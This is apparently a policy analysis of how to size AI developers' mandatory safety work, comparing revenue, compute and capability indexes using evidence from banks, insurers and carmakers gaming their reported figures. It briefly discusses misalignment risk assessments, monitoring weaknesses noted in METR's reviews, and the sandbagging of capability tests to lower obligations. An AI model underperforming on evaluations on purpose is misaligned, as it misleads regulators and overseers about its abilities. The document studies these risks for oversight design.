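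*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would impose binding duties from the start. It covers a developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has also spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Having no sales wouldn't exempt the invented laboratory, because a run of 5 × 10^26 operations costs about $700 million at $2 a chip-hour. The large seller and the small firm would be exempt. A developer that trained a frontier model two years ago and now only runs it would apparently be exempt too, because the spending test counts only the past year.

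The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability. Compute and spending would determine which developers are covered, and each developer's safety framework would have to state the test results or model behaviour that trigger safeguards. Federal officials would set minimum standards for those frameworks and examine the companies themselves. Private assessors would take on part of the work only if a reliable market developed. In an emergency, the government could halt development or use of a model for 72 hours, or longer if it went to court. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

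ARI describes its standards as a rising floor. Each review could make them stricter, and none could leave the public with a smaller safety margin than the one before. The technical requirements could still be relaxed if safety methods improved. That flexibility matters because a required share of compute that could never fall would force companies to keep using chips they no longer needed for safety. But ARI's floor applies to the quality of safety work, and ARI sets no minimum amount. Under its proposal, developers would file quarterly reports that include the share of compute they devote to autonomous AI research. Federal examiners with access to those reports could also check whether developers met a minimum safety share, if Congress added one, whereas IFP's guidelines would first need someone with the power to enforce them.

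## Which measure follows risk as AI becomes cheaper to build

A better training method can give a developer a stronger model for less money and fewer operations. Spending and computing power would then fall as the danger rose, and a more dangerous model could fall below a threshold tied to either one. Supporters of the rival measures disagree about how much this matters, which depends on what developers do with the savings.

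### When an index beats a fixed floor

In climate policy, a government can cap carbon dioxide emissions at a fixed amount or index the cap, letting it rise and fall with the country's economic output. Newell and Pizer (2008) worked out in *Indexed Regulation* when the indexed cap is better. An index helps if its changes reflect how strict the rule should be, but it also changes for unrelated reasons, which moves the cap away from the right level. Newell and Pizer found that neither cap was better everywhere, and that indexed caps tend to suit countries whose output is fairly steady and whose emissions follow it closely.

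In their model the uncertain quantity is the cost of cutting emissions, while for a safety floor it is the risk. The algebra is the same, because the loss depends only on the squared distance between the rule and the ideal. Let R be the floor that a fully informed regulator would choose, which rises with risk, and let I be the index. Measure both as multiples of their expected values, so that each is expected to equal 1. The rule is then:

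floor = 1 + b × (I − 1)

The slope, b, sets how strongly the floor responds to revenue. A plain percentage has a slope of 1, so if revenue is 30 percent higher than expected, the floor is also 30 percent higher.

A fixed floor misses the ideal by R − 1. The variance of that error, meaning its average square, is sd(R)², where sd is the standard deviation, a measure of how far a quantity typically strays from its expected value. The indexed floor misses by (R − 1) − b × (I − 1), and the variance of that error is:

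sd(R)² + b² × sd(I)² − 2 × b × corr(R, I) × sd(R) × sd(I)

The middle term is the noise that the index adds. The last term is the benefit of following it, which depends on the correlation between R and I, a number from −1 to 1. Indexing wins when the benefit exceeds the noise. Dividing both by 2 × b × sd(I) × sd(R) gives the test:

corr(R, I) > b × sd(I) / (2 × sd(R))

Suppose the right floor has a standard deviation of 0.5, the index has a standard deviation of 0.8, and the slope is 1. The fixed floor's error variance is 0.25 whatever the correlation between the index and the right floor. The indexed floor has a lower error variance only if that correlation exceeds 0.8 / (2 × 0.5), which is 0.8.

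| Correlation | Error variance at slope 1 | Best slope | Error variance at the best slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.25 |

Even at a correlation of 0.5, a plain percentage nearly doubles the error. A gentler slope prevents this. Newell and Pizer prove that a rule whose average level and slope are set separately never does worse than a fixed rule, as long as the regulator knows the correlation and sets the slope accordingly. They note that such rules are very rare in practice. Most actual indexed rules are plain multiples, such as the American limit on grams of lead per gallon of petrol.

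Nobody has measured these correlations for AI, and a chart of recent years would mislead. Revenue, compute and capability all rose steeply from 2023 to 2026, so any two of them look closely related, but lawmakers could have matched that shared growth with a schedule of increases fixed in advance. The test is whether the index exceeds expectations when the danger does. A cheap new training method, for example, can unexpectedly raise risk while lowering spending.

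The squared error is also the same whether a floor is $500 million too high or too low. A regulator who fears catastrophe would probably accept a noisier index if its errors were mostly on the high side.

### One developer over two years

A hypothetical developer would owe $1 billion of safety work a year under any one of five rules. Over two years, it finds much cheaper ways to train its models, and its product sells well.

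| Index | At the start | Two years later | Floor two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | $10 billion | $6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Revenue | $8 billion | $20 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $0.4 billion |
| Total compute | 100 units | 200 units | $2 billion |
| Capability | 165 ECI points | 180 ECI points | $8 billion |

Each of the first four floors is proportional to its index. The capability floor doubles with every five-point gain, following the rule of thumb behind ptd's proposal, so a 15-point gain multiplies it by eight.

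A gain of 15 points probably makes the developer's models more dangerous. Yet the floors on research spending and on the largest run both fell, so leaving the duty at $1 billion would have been better than either. A steeper slope would only make them fall further.

Cheaper computing partly justifies the spending floor. If chip-hours now cost half as much, $600 million buys a fifth more computing than $1 billion used to. But salaries don't fall with chip prices, and the developer's capability researchers also get cheaper computing. The spending floor therefore pays for roughly the same safety research as before, even though the models are considerably stronger.

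Revenue and total compute both moved in the same direction as risk. For revenue this was partly luck, because a price war could have reduced it. Total compute is more firmly tied to risk, because more chips can run more experiments and more copies of a model.

The capability floor also moved in the right direction, but at $8 billion it exceeds the developer's whole research budget. That might be correct if the danger really is eight times as great. But if the right floor is now $3 billion, the fixed floor is $2 billion too low and the capability floor is $5 billion too high. The capability floor rose by $7 billion when it should have risen by $2 billion, so it moved three and a half times as far as it should have. In Newell and Pizer's model, an index that moves a rule in the right direction loses its whole advantage over a fixed rule once it moves the rule by about twice the right amount.

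Recent progress has also been faster than the example assumes. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Data* reports that Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis found the best models gaining about 15.5 points a year, up from about 8.2 before early 2024. At that pace, the best models would gain 31 points in two years, and the floor would rise to about $74 billion. Legislators who assumed 8.2 points a year when writing a law in 2023 would have expected a floor of just under $10 billion after two years.

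A drafter can correct how fast a duty grows much more easily than whether it grows or shrinks. Doubling the duty every ten points instead of every five gives $2.8 billion after a 15-point gain, and adding a flat $100 million per point gives $2.5 billion. An agency could revise these numbers in the statute. But if the duty is a percentage of a research budget, changing the percentage won't make the budget grow when research gets cheaper.

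### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Estimates of how fast training costs are falling vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Several well-known estimates are near the bottom of that range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three: Epoch AI's finding that the compute requirement halves about every eight months (nearly a threefold gain per year), Anthropic's Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of about threefold. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because Epoch's figure is for the compute used to train a model, while Gundlach and colleagues started from the price of using open models and divided out the falling price of hardware.

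The highest estimate in the range comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of more capable AI. For each level on a benchmark index, the analysis finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to estimate how fast the requirement fell. A subjectively weighted average over the levels suggests that it fell by a factor of about 60 a year, halving every two months. One commenter on the analysis thought 60 was too high and 3 too low.

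Part of the disagreement is about whose costs are falling. In catch-up progress, a follower matches what a leader has already done, often by distilling the leader's model. A frontier developer has no stronger model to copy, so its savings are probably smaller.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that almost all the evidence points to a several-fold fall each year in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, possibly tenfold or more. It adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data, and that new algorithms may contribute less than people had assumed. That would favour research spending over training compute as a measure, because research spending includes what a developer pays for data.

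The table applies three rates from this range to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. The costs again assume $2 a chip-hour and chips running at 40 percent of full speed.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Operations needed after two years | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | $15 million |
| 10 times | 10^24 | $1.4 million |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | $39,000 |

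The same run costs about $139 million today. At the slowest rate, an equally capable model would still be just above the European threshold after two years and would drop below it about a month later. At the fastest rate, a graduate student could pay to train one. Barnett warns that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett also classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because people can't be made to forget a method.

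One fix is to count "effective compute", which multiplies the operations used by the improvement in methods since some base year. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. In the two-year example, the largest run shrank to two-fifths of its earlier size. If methods improved threefold a year, effective compute still rose 3.6 times, so the floor would be $3.6 billion instead of $0.4 billion. At tenfold a year, it would be $40 billion. The adjustment moves the floor in the right direction, but how fast the floor moves depends on a rate of improvement that experts can't estimate to within a factor of ten.

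Running a model is getting cheaper too. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost per unit of inference fell by 90 percent in 18 months. A developer can pass such savings on to customers, or run its models for longer on each query at the same price.

### From compute to scores

Even with unchanged methods, compute predicts a model's loss, or average error, better than it predicts what the model can do. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a common way of forecasting scores in two steps. The first predicts the loss:

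loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no amount of training removes, and researchers estimate the other constants from past runs. The second step turns the loss into a test score with an S-shaped curve:

score = a / (1 + e^(−b × (L₀ − loss))) + d

L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and here b sets how steep the curve is. With b = 10, L₀ = 2, a = 1 and d = 0, reducing the loss from 2.6 to 2.4 raises the score from 0.2 to 1.8 percent, while reducing it from 2.1 to 1.9 raises the score from 27 to 73 percent. A floor proportional to training compute would treat the two improvements alike if they took the same increase in compute.

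Some tests don't fit the curve. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite studies in which scores levelled off while the loss kept improving, and benchmarks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Averaging many tests, as the ECI does, smooths out much of these irregularities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places models on its scale without assuming anything about how capability depends on training compute, so the scale is a fair check on compute. It too found efficiency rising faster than earlier work had estimated, though the results were broadly in line. If efficiency at least triples each year, two models with the same score, trained a year apart, can differ threefold or more in training compute.

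Inference compute further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Researchers have found that accuracy often rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. If each increase adds ten points, a model that scores 50 percent after writing 1,000 tokens would score 70 percent after writing 100,000, with no change in its training compute.

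A floor on total compute does include that extra thinking, but how much a developer owes depends on the unit. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measured the growth of the world's AI chips in two ways. Their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, while the amount of work AI agents could do on them grew 4.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. A developer whose chips changed in the same way would owe 2.6 times as much under a floor that counts arithmetic, while running 4.6 times as much agent work.

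The danger from AI depends partly on how many agents are running. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. A capability score does not change with the number of copies of a model, which is a reason to keep total compute as the base for obligations even where capability sets the rate.

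### Where the savings went

In the two-year example, research spending falls by 40 percent. Compute spending has not fallen like that at the leading developers that publish figures. Josh You estimates that it has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Both companies spent far more on compute as each unit of capability became cheaper.

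Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a classic case of the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it in total. If the price of a task falls by 90 percent and customers buy twenty times as many, spending doubles. Mantell and Stewart reported in June 2026 on a model in which the world's capacity to produce tokens grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. As long as demand grows faster than capacity, a developer that frees some chips will have buyers for them.

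The evidence is thinner for the other leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. DeepMind's computing power could have fallen without the estimate showing it, though a fall would be surprising in a year when the largest cloud companies were investing nearly $700 billion.

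Research spending is harder to track than compute. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* separates research computing from other costs at only three companies, Anthropic and the Chinese developers Minimax and Z.ai, and can't isolate Anthropic's staff costs. A developer's research budget could have shrunk while its customer business drove the total up, though this is unlikely.

Reinvestment raises a safety floor tied to spending, but too slowly. If a developer's spending grows fourfold a year and its methods become three times as efficient each year, the effective resources behind its models grow twelvefold a year. After two years, its safety floor is 16 times as high, while its effective resources are 144 times as great. Effective resources don't measure danger, which may have grown by much less.

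A company's largest training run can shrink even while its spending rises sharply. Some of Anthropic's frontier models of 2026 took relatively little compute to train, so a floor based on its largest run could have missed most of the growth in its computing. The shrinking training run is therefore the more realistic of the two falling numbers in the example.

Spending could still fall later. Investors might lose patience, although Epoch AI judged in an August 2026 case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. Regulation is a more likely cause. In Larsen and Dean's illustration of a cap on capability research, all research, including safety, drops from 68 to 30 percent of a developer's compute. A safety floor set as a share of total compute would not change, but one set as a share of research compute would fall by more than half on the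 day the cap took effect, just after the government had decided that the danger justified slowing down.

This all applies to companies at the frontier, which have reason to reinvest their savings to stay ahead. A follower that only wants last year's abilities can keep the savings. Its revenue, spending and compute may all be small, and of the five measures only a capability score would reflect what it had built. Barnett also notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run.

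### Capability and risk

Of the five measures, capability follows risk most closely, and in the second half of 2026 METR had an unusual chance to compare the two at one company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the danger from the models the company had by 15 July. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend, rests on several separate claims: that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe, undetected misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that if a model did try to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would probably stop it in most of the cases considered.

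Only the first of those claims is about capability. As a rough simplification:

risk = chance the model is able × chance it tries × chance the safeguards fail

Suppose two developers have models with the same ECI score, both certainly able to do serious harm. For the first developer, the chance that the model attempts serious harm is 1 percent and the chance that the safeguards fail is 10 percent, so the risk is 0.1 percent. For the second, the chances are 10 and 50 percent, so the risk is 5 percent. A capability floor would require the same share of compute from both, although the second developer's model is fifty times as dangerous.

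Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report. METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

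The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is just one informed judgment. If it is right, it strengthens the case for using capability as the measure. When limited ability is the main thing preventing a catastrophe, each gain in ability removes some protection, so score and risk should be highly correlated. The review also suggests that risk won't rise evenly with the score. Risk may hardly change over the next ten points, then climb steeply once models can act without being caught. After that, differences in training and safeguards would matter more, and models from different companies could have the same score but pose very different dangers.

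Measuring risk directly wouldn't remove the difficulty. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. If a method would give a low result whether the risk was low or high, its results would have little correlation with the actual risk.

A second review, on AI that automates AI research, was based on much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this danger. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to come while the risk is still low. A floor tied to that threshold might have required Anthropic to do more safety work from July, before the danger arrived.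 But even with extensive non-public data, METR couldn't say definitely whether the models had crossed the threshold. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

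## What firms have done when they report the number that sets their duty

Supporters of the different measures also disagree about how much to trust the companies that report them. A capability score is a better indicator of danger than revenue is, but a developer has more control over how its model performs on a test than over how much its customers paid. A cruder measure might therefore work better if it is harder for the company to falsify.

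No developer has yet worked under a safety floor, so the best evidence comes from other industries. Chinese manufacturers, American health insurers, German banks and European carmakers have reported numbers that determined their obligations, and researchers have measured how these firms responded.

### Research spending in China

China's InnoCom programme gives high-technology companies a lower tax rate if they spend enough on research relative to their sales. After a reform in 2008, the ordinary rate was 25 percent and the InnoCom rate 15 percent. Small companies had to spend 6 percent of sales on research, medium-sized ones 4 percent and large ones 3 percent. For a large company with $1 billion in sales and $100 million in taxable profit, raising research spending from $29 million to $30 million could save about $10 million in tax.

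*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Unusually many companies reported research spending just above the threshold that qualified companies of their size for a tax cut, but not just above the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies showed no clustering before 2008, when they already paid a lower rate, but began to cluster after a reform removed that advantage. The tax cut therefore probably caused the clustering.

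Some of the extra research was real. To find out how much wasn't, the researchers looked at other administrative expenses, such as office salaries and travel, which Chinese accounting rules put in the same category as research. Among large companies, these expenses dropped abruptly at the threshold by 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending a large company needed to qualify.

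Chen and colleagues then fitted a model of how large companies choose between doing research and relabelling other costs as research. They estimate that relabelled costs made up 24.2 percent of reported research spending on average, from about 4 percent at the tenth percentile of companies to 42 percent at the ninetieth. The estimate depends on the model, and some companies may really have cut office costs to pay for research. When the researchers assumed that a quarter of the drop in office costs was real, their other main estimates hardly changed.

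This happened even though companies had to pass a special audit to get the lower rate. An auditor could confirm that a company had paid a salary but would find it harder to tell whether the employee had done research.

Companies could also have reached the threshold by reporting lower sales, but the researchers found no sign that they did. The tax office held invoices from the companies' trading partners, which made a false sales figure easier to detect. Managers also had a personal reason not to understate sales, because sales counted towards their job evaluations. In the same tax returns, companies manipulated research spending, which depended on their own classification, but not sales, which outsiders could contradict. This is good evidence for basing obligations on revenue, or on computing rented from an outside supplier, rather than on research spending.

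If AI developers relabelled the same share of their work under a 25 percent safety floor, real safety work would reach only about 19 percent. If the floor were set as a share of capability research, they would have a second reason to relabel, because moving a project into the safety budget would also reduce the capability research used to calculate the floor.

A regulator could watch a handful of AI developers much more closely than Chinese officials could watch hundreds of thousands of manufacturers. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, when relabelling is common, a threshold can produce real research more cheaply than a tax credit open to everyone, because officials can concentrate their audits on fewer companies. But AI auditors would find it harder to separate safety research from product work, which often overlap, than to see that office travel is not research.

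### A minimum share of health insurance premiums

Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required American health insurers to spend at least 80 percent of premiums from individuals and small employers, and 85 percent of premiums from large employers, on medical claims and improving care. If an insurer collects $100 from individual customers and spends $79, it must refund $1. A rule that made AI developers spend 5 percent of revenue on safety would work much the same way.

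Lawmakers hoped insurers would lower their premiums, but an insurer can also comply by paying out more. The rule also weakens its reason to keep costs down. If the insurer that spent $79 negotiates lower hospital prices and spends only $78, it has to refund the dollar it saved and still pay the negotiators.

*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) used data from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers that had typically spent less than the new minimum with insurers that already met it. In the individual market, claims costs at the insurers that had fallen short rose by about 7 percent relative to the others, roughly as much as they needed to comply. The increase reached about 11 percent after two years. For employers' policies, the estimate was 2 percent, but it was imprecise. Premiums showed some sign of falling in the first year, but this faded, and overall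 they hardly changed.

Most of the increase came from insurers spending more, and little of it from relabelling costs. Insurers could most easily hide administrative costs in programmes to improve the quality of care, but these programmes used only about 1 percent of premiums. Accounting adjustments of all kinds raised the reported ratio by only 2 percentage points more at insurers that would otherwise have owed refunds than at others.

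It isn't clear what the money paid for. Some of it probably went on more generous cover, and Marone told the American Economic Association that it had most likely lowered some patients' own costs. The rest may have gone on higher prices for the same treatment. Other parts of the health law also took effect around 2011, including cover for customers' children up to age 26. But Cicala and colleagues calculate that even if enrolment at the affected insurers had grown by 20 percent, the new customers would have had to cost 42 percent more than the old ones to explain the result.

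An AI developer under a revenue floor would also have little reason to save money. If it found a way to run its safety tests at half the cost, it would have to spend the difference on something else that counted toward the floor. That spending would be wasteful unless the developer had more good research to do.

Insurers pay most claims to doctors and hospitals, which would notice if the money never arrived. Most of an AI developer's safety spending would stay inside the company, so there would be no outside payee to notice missing money. Some insurers also make internal payments, because they now own medical practices that they pay. An insurer that overpays its own clinic by $10 counts the extra $10 toward its required minimum, while the parent company keeps the money. AIR (2026), a research organisation, warns that such payments can mask profits in Medicare Advantage, the privately run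 version of the US public health insurance programme for older people.

UnitedHealth Group, which owns both the insurer UnitedHealthcare and the medical provider Optum, is the largest example. *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers* (Arnold and Fulton, 2025) compared what insurers paid Optum with what they paid other providers. The ratio was 17 percent higher at UnitedHealthcare than at its competitors, and 61 percent higher where UnitedHealthcare had at least a quarter of the market. The study is descriptive, so it can't show why. Healthcare Dive reported that UnitedHealth strongly disputed the findings and said its insurer pays Optum and other providers similar rates.

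According to the think tank FREOPP, the rules don't require an arm's-length test, which would check whether an internal payment matches the price unrelated companies would agree on. A safety floor set in dollars would need one. Otherwise, a developer could buy $200 million of model evaluations from its own subsidiary for $300 million and count all $300 million as safety spending. A floor set in chip-hours avoids this because an inflated price doesn't add computing.

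### German banks and their own estimates of risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under the older method, a bank generally needed €8 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending to a company. The Basel II international rules, introduced in 2007, let banks instead use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year. A lower estimate means a lower capital requirement, so the rule closely resembles a safety floor that rises with measured danger.

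Supervisors had to approve every model, and a bank had to show it had used the model internally for at least three years. Approval took time, so banks moved their loans to the new method one portfolio at a time. During the transition, one bank's estimate for a company might determine how much capital the bank needed, while another bank's estimate for the same company had no effect on its requirement.

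Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared banks' estimates of companies' probability of default in German loan records for 2008 to 2012. For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22 to 29 percent lower when it affected the bank's capital requirement. Correcting a mid-range estimate would have raised the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

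The shortfall was larger when the researchers compared the estimates with actual defaults. They sorted almost 238,000 loan records into four equal groups.

| Bank's estimate of the probability of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, using the bank's estimate | The same, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
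| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If capital requirements had been based on actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of about 76 percent. The recession doesn't explain the gap, because it lasted through the recovery.

Banks charged higher interest on the loans covered by the new method, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. Their underestimates of risk were also largest where they were most useful, at banks with little spare capital and on loans where a small change in the estimate had a large effect. Most of the error came from new loans. Supervisors would have noticed a sudden fall in the estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new method, but there wasn't one.

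Behn and colleagues don't allege fraud, and part of the error may have been unintentional. The bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will tend to offer it the cheapest loan, win the business and record the lowest estimate of its risk. The researchers doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would still adapt to the incentives those models created.

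Regulators later added a cruder rule, the leverage ratio, as a backstop. It requires a bank's core capital to equal at least 3 percent of its total exposure, mainly its loans and other assets, whatever their risk. The risk-based minimum for the same kind of capital is 6 percent of assets weighted by risk. For a bank with €100 billion of loans and an average risk weight of 60 percent, the risk-based rule requires €3.6 billion of capital. If the bank's models reduce the average weight to 40 percent, that requirement falls to €2.4 billion, but the leverage ratio still requires €3 billion.

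The leverage ratio's weakness is that it requires as much capital for a safe government bond as for a risky loan of the same size. A bank at the 3 percent minimum can therefore sell bonds and make risky loans without raising more capital, until the risk-based rule requires it. The two rules work better together, since the leverage ratio limits how much a bank can gain from optimistic models and the risk-based rule limits how much risk it can take.

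A newer reform limits the models more directly by stopping a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what the standard method would give. For an unsecured company loan of €100, the standard method requires €8 of capital, and 72.5 percent of that is €5.80, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied for the safest-looking loans. But the limit applies to the bank as a whole, so a bank could still hold too little capital against those loans if its other lending had high requirements.

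For AI, the equivalent of the leverage ratio would be a minimum share of total compute that a developer owes regardless of its model's score. Suppose a developer with 400,000 chips understates the score, so that the formula requires 5 percent of its compute instead of 25 percent. With a 10 percent minimum, it would owe 40,000 chips instead of 20,000, but it would have owed 100,000 had it reported the score accurately.

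A capability score is easier to check than a bank's estimate, because outside testers can rerun the test. An estimate of catastrophic risk is much harder to check than either. Researchers could compare forecasts with results within a few years because thousands of the German loans went into default, but no regulator will ever have enough results to check a developer's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year.

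More inspectors would help with both. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. The same number of staff could provide a resident team of 20 at each of the about five frontier developers.

### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

Since 2009 the European Union has limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sells. The official figure for each model comes from a laboratory test, which manufacturers can prepare for. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT 2016) compared official figures with drivers' actual fuel use and found that emissions on the road exceeded the official values by about 9 percent in 2001 and 42 percent in 2015. The gap more than doubled after 2009.

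Part of any such gap has innocent causes. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the evidence, confirms that driving style, traffic and the way people equip their cars strongly affect fuel use. Those factors could explain a steady gap, but they less convincingly explain one that grew so quickly after the limits arrived. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, the Cato Institute's summary of research by the economists Reynaert and Sallee (2021), reports that about 65 percent of the improvement in laboratory tests since the policy began was false.

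The same research found that car buyers gained overall despite the misleading official figures, because gaming the test saved manufacturers money and they passed some of the savings on through lower prices. The extra emissions harmed everyone else. An AI developer's customers might likewise get cheaper service if the company understated its models' abilities and did less safety work, so a regulator shouldn't expect them to complain.

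Europe introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017. According to ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024), petrol, diesel and hybrid cars built in 2022 emitted about 162 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road. Their official value would have been 118 grams under the old test, which equals about 143 grams under the new one by ICCT's conversion factor of 1.21. The more accurate test therefore narrowed the gap between official and road emissions from 37 percent to about 14 percent, although the cars were no cleaner. From 2009 to 2022, official emissions fell by 19.5 percent on the old scale, while emissions on the road fell by only 5.8 percent.

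ICCT's data came from a website where drivers record their fuel use. Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* reports that the carmakers' association ACEA objected that such data are not fully representative and said the only official source was the fuel meters required in new cars since 2021. InsideEVs reported that the first official data from those meters, covering more than 617,000 cars, showed even larger gaps of 23.7 percent for petrol cars and 18.1 percent for diesels.

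The meters are a good model for checking a company's figures. Manufacturers collect the readings, but national inspectors also read the meters during routine vehicle inspections, according to the European Environment Agency. If a manufacturer altered its data, the inspectors' readings might not match. ICCT's *Coming back to reality* (2022) points out that the method still depends on accurate meters.

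So far, road data have done more to expose the gap than to change what manufacturers owe, and manufacturers who can't hide the gap can still lobby against using it. In 2017 Europe had on-road limits for air pollutants but none for carbon dioxide, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). The EU corrected the official values for plug-in hybrids in 2025 and plans another correction in 2027. But electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reported that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend later corrections.

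A laboratory emissions test closely resembles a capability test under a rising safety floor, because in both the company wants a low result and knows roughly what the test involves. Poor instructions or sandbagging could lower a model's score, much as special preparation lowers a car's measured emissions.

AI regulators could more easily check models already on sale, because within days they could test the version that customers use. The public has no access to models that a developer uses only internally, so an auditor would have to observe them at work inside the company. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so regulators would also have to act much faster than Europe did with cars. Europe took 16 years from the 9 percent gap of 2001 to introduce a better test.

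### Who could check each AI measure

A resident auditor could compare a developer's reports with its job logs and question the people who ran the jobs. But an auditor who sees only what the company provides can miss the same things that supervisors missed when they approved the German banks' models. The strongest checks therefore use records or tests that the developer doesn't control. For training compute, checks also need a capability test, because the compute total doesn't reflect the gains from distillation and longer reasoning.

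| Measure | Who holds the data | Cheapest way to lower the number | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | The developer, with partial records at the tax office | Book model training as product work | Compare the accounts with job logs, staff records and research claims on tax returns |
| Revenue | The developer, its financial auditor and the cloud companies that sell its models | Make a cloud company the seller, so that only the developer's share counts | Ask cloud companies what the final customers paid |
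| Training compute | The developer and any cloud company that hosts the training run | Train a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs and let it reason for longer | Trace the training data to its source and test the finished model |
| Total compute | The developer, chip sellers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers | Leave out chips that a partner runs for the developer | Compare the report with chip sales, cloud bills and electricity use |
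| Measured capability | The developer before release, and anyone who tests the model afterwards | Test the model with poor tools or too little time to reason | Give outside testers a legal right to repeat the tests, including on internal models |
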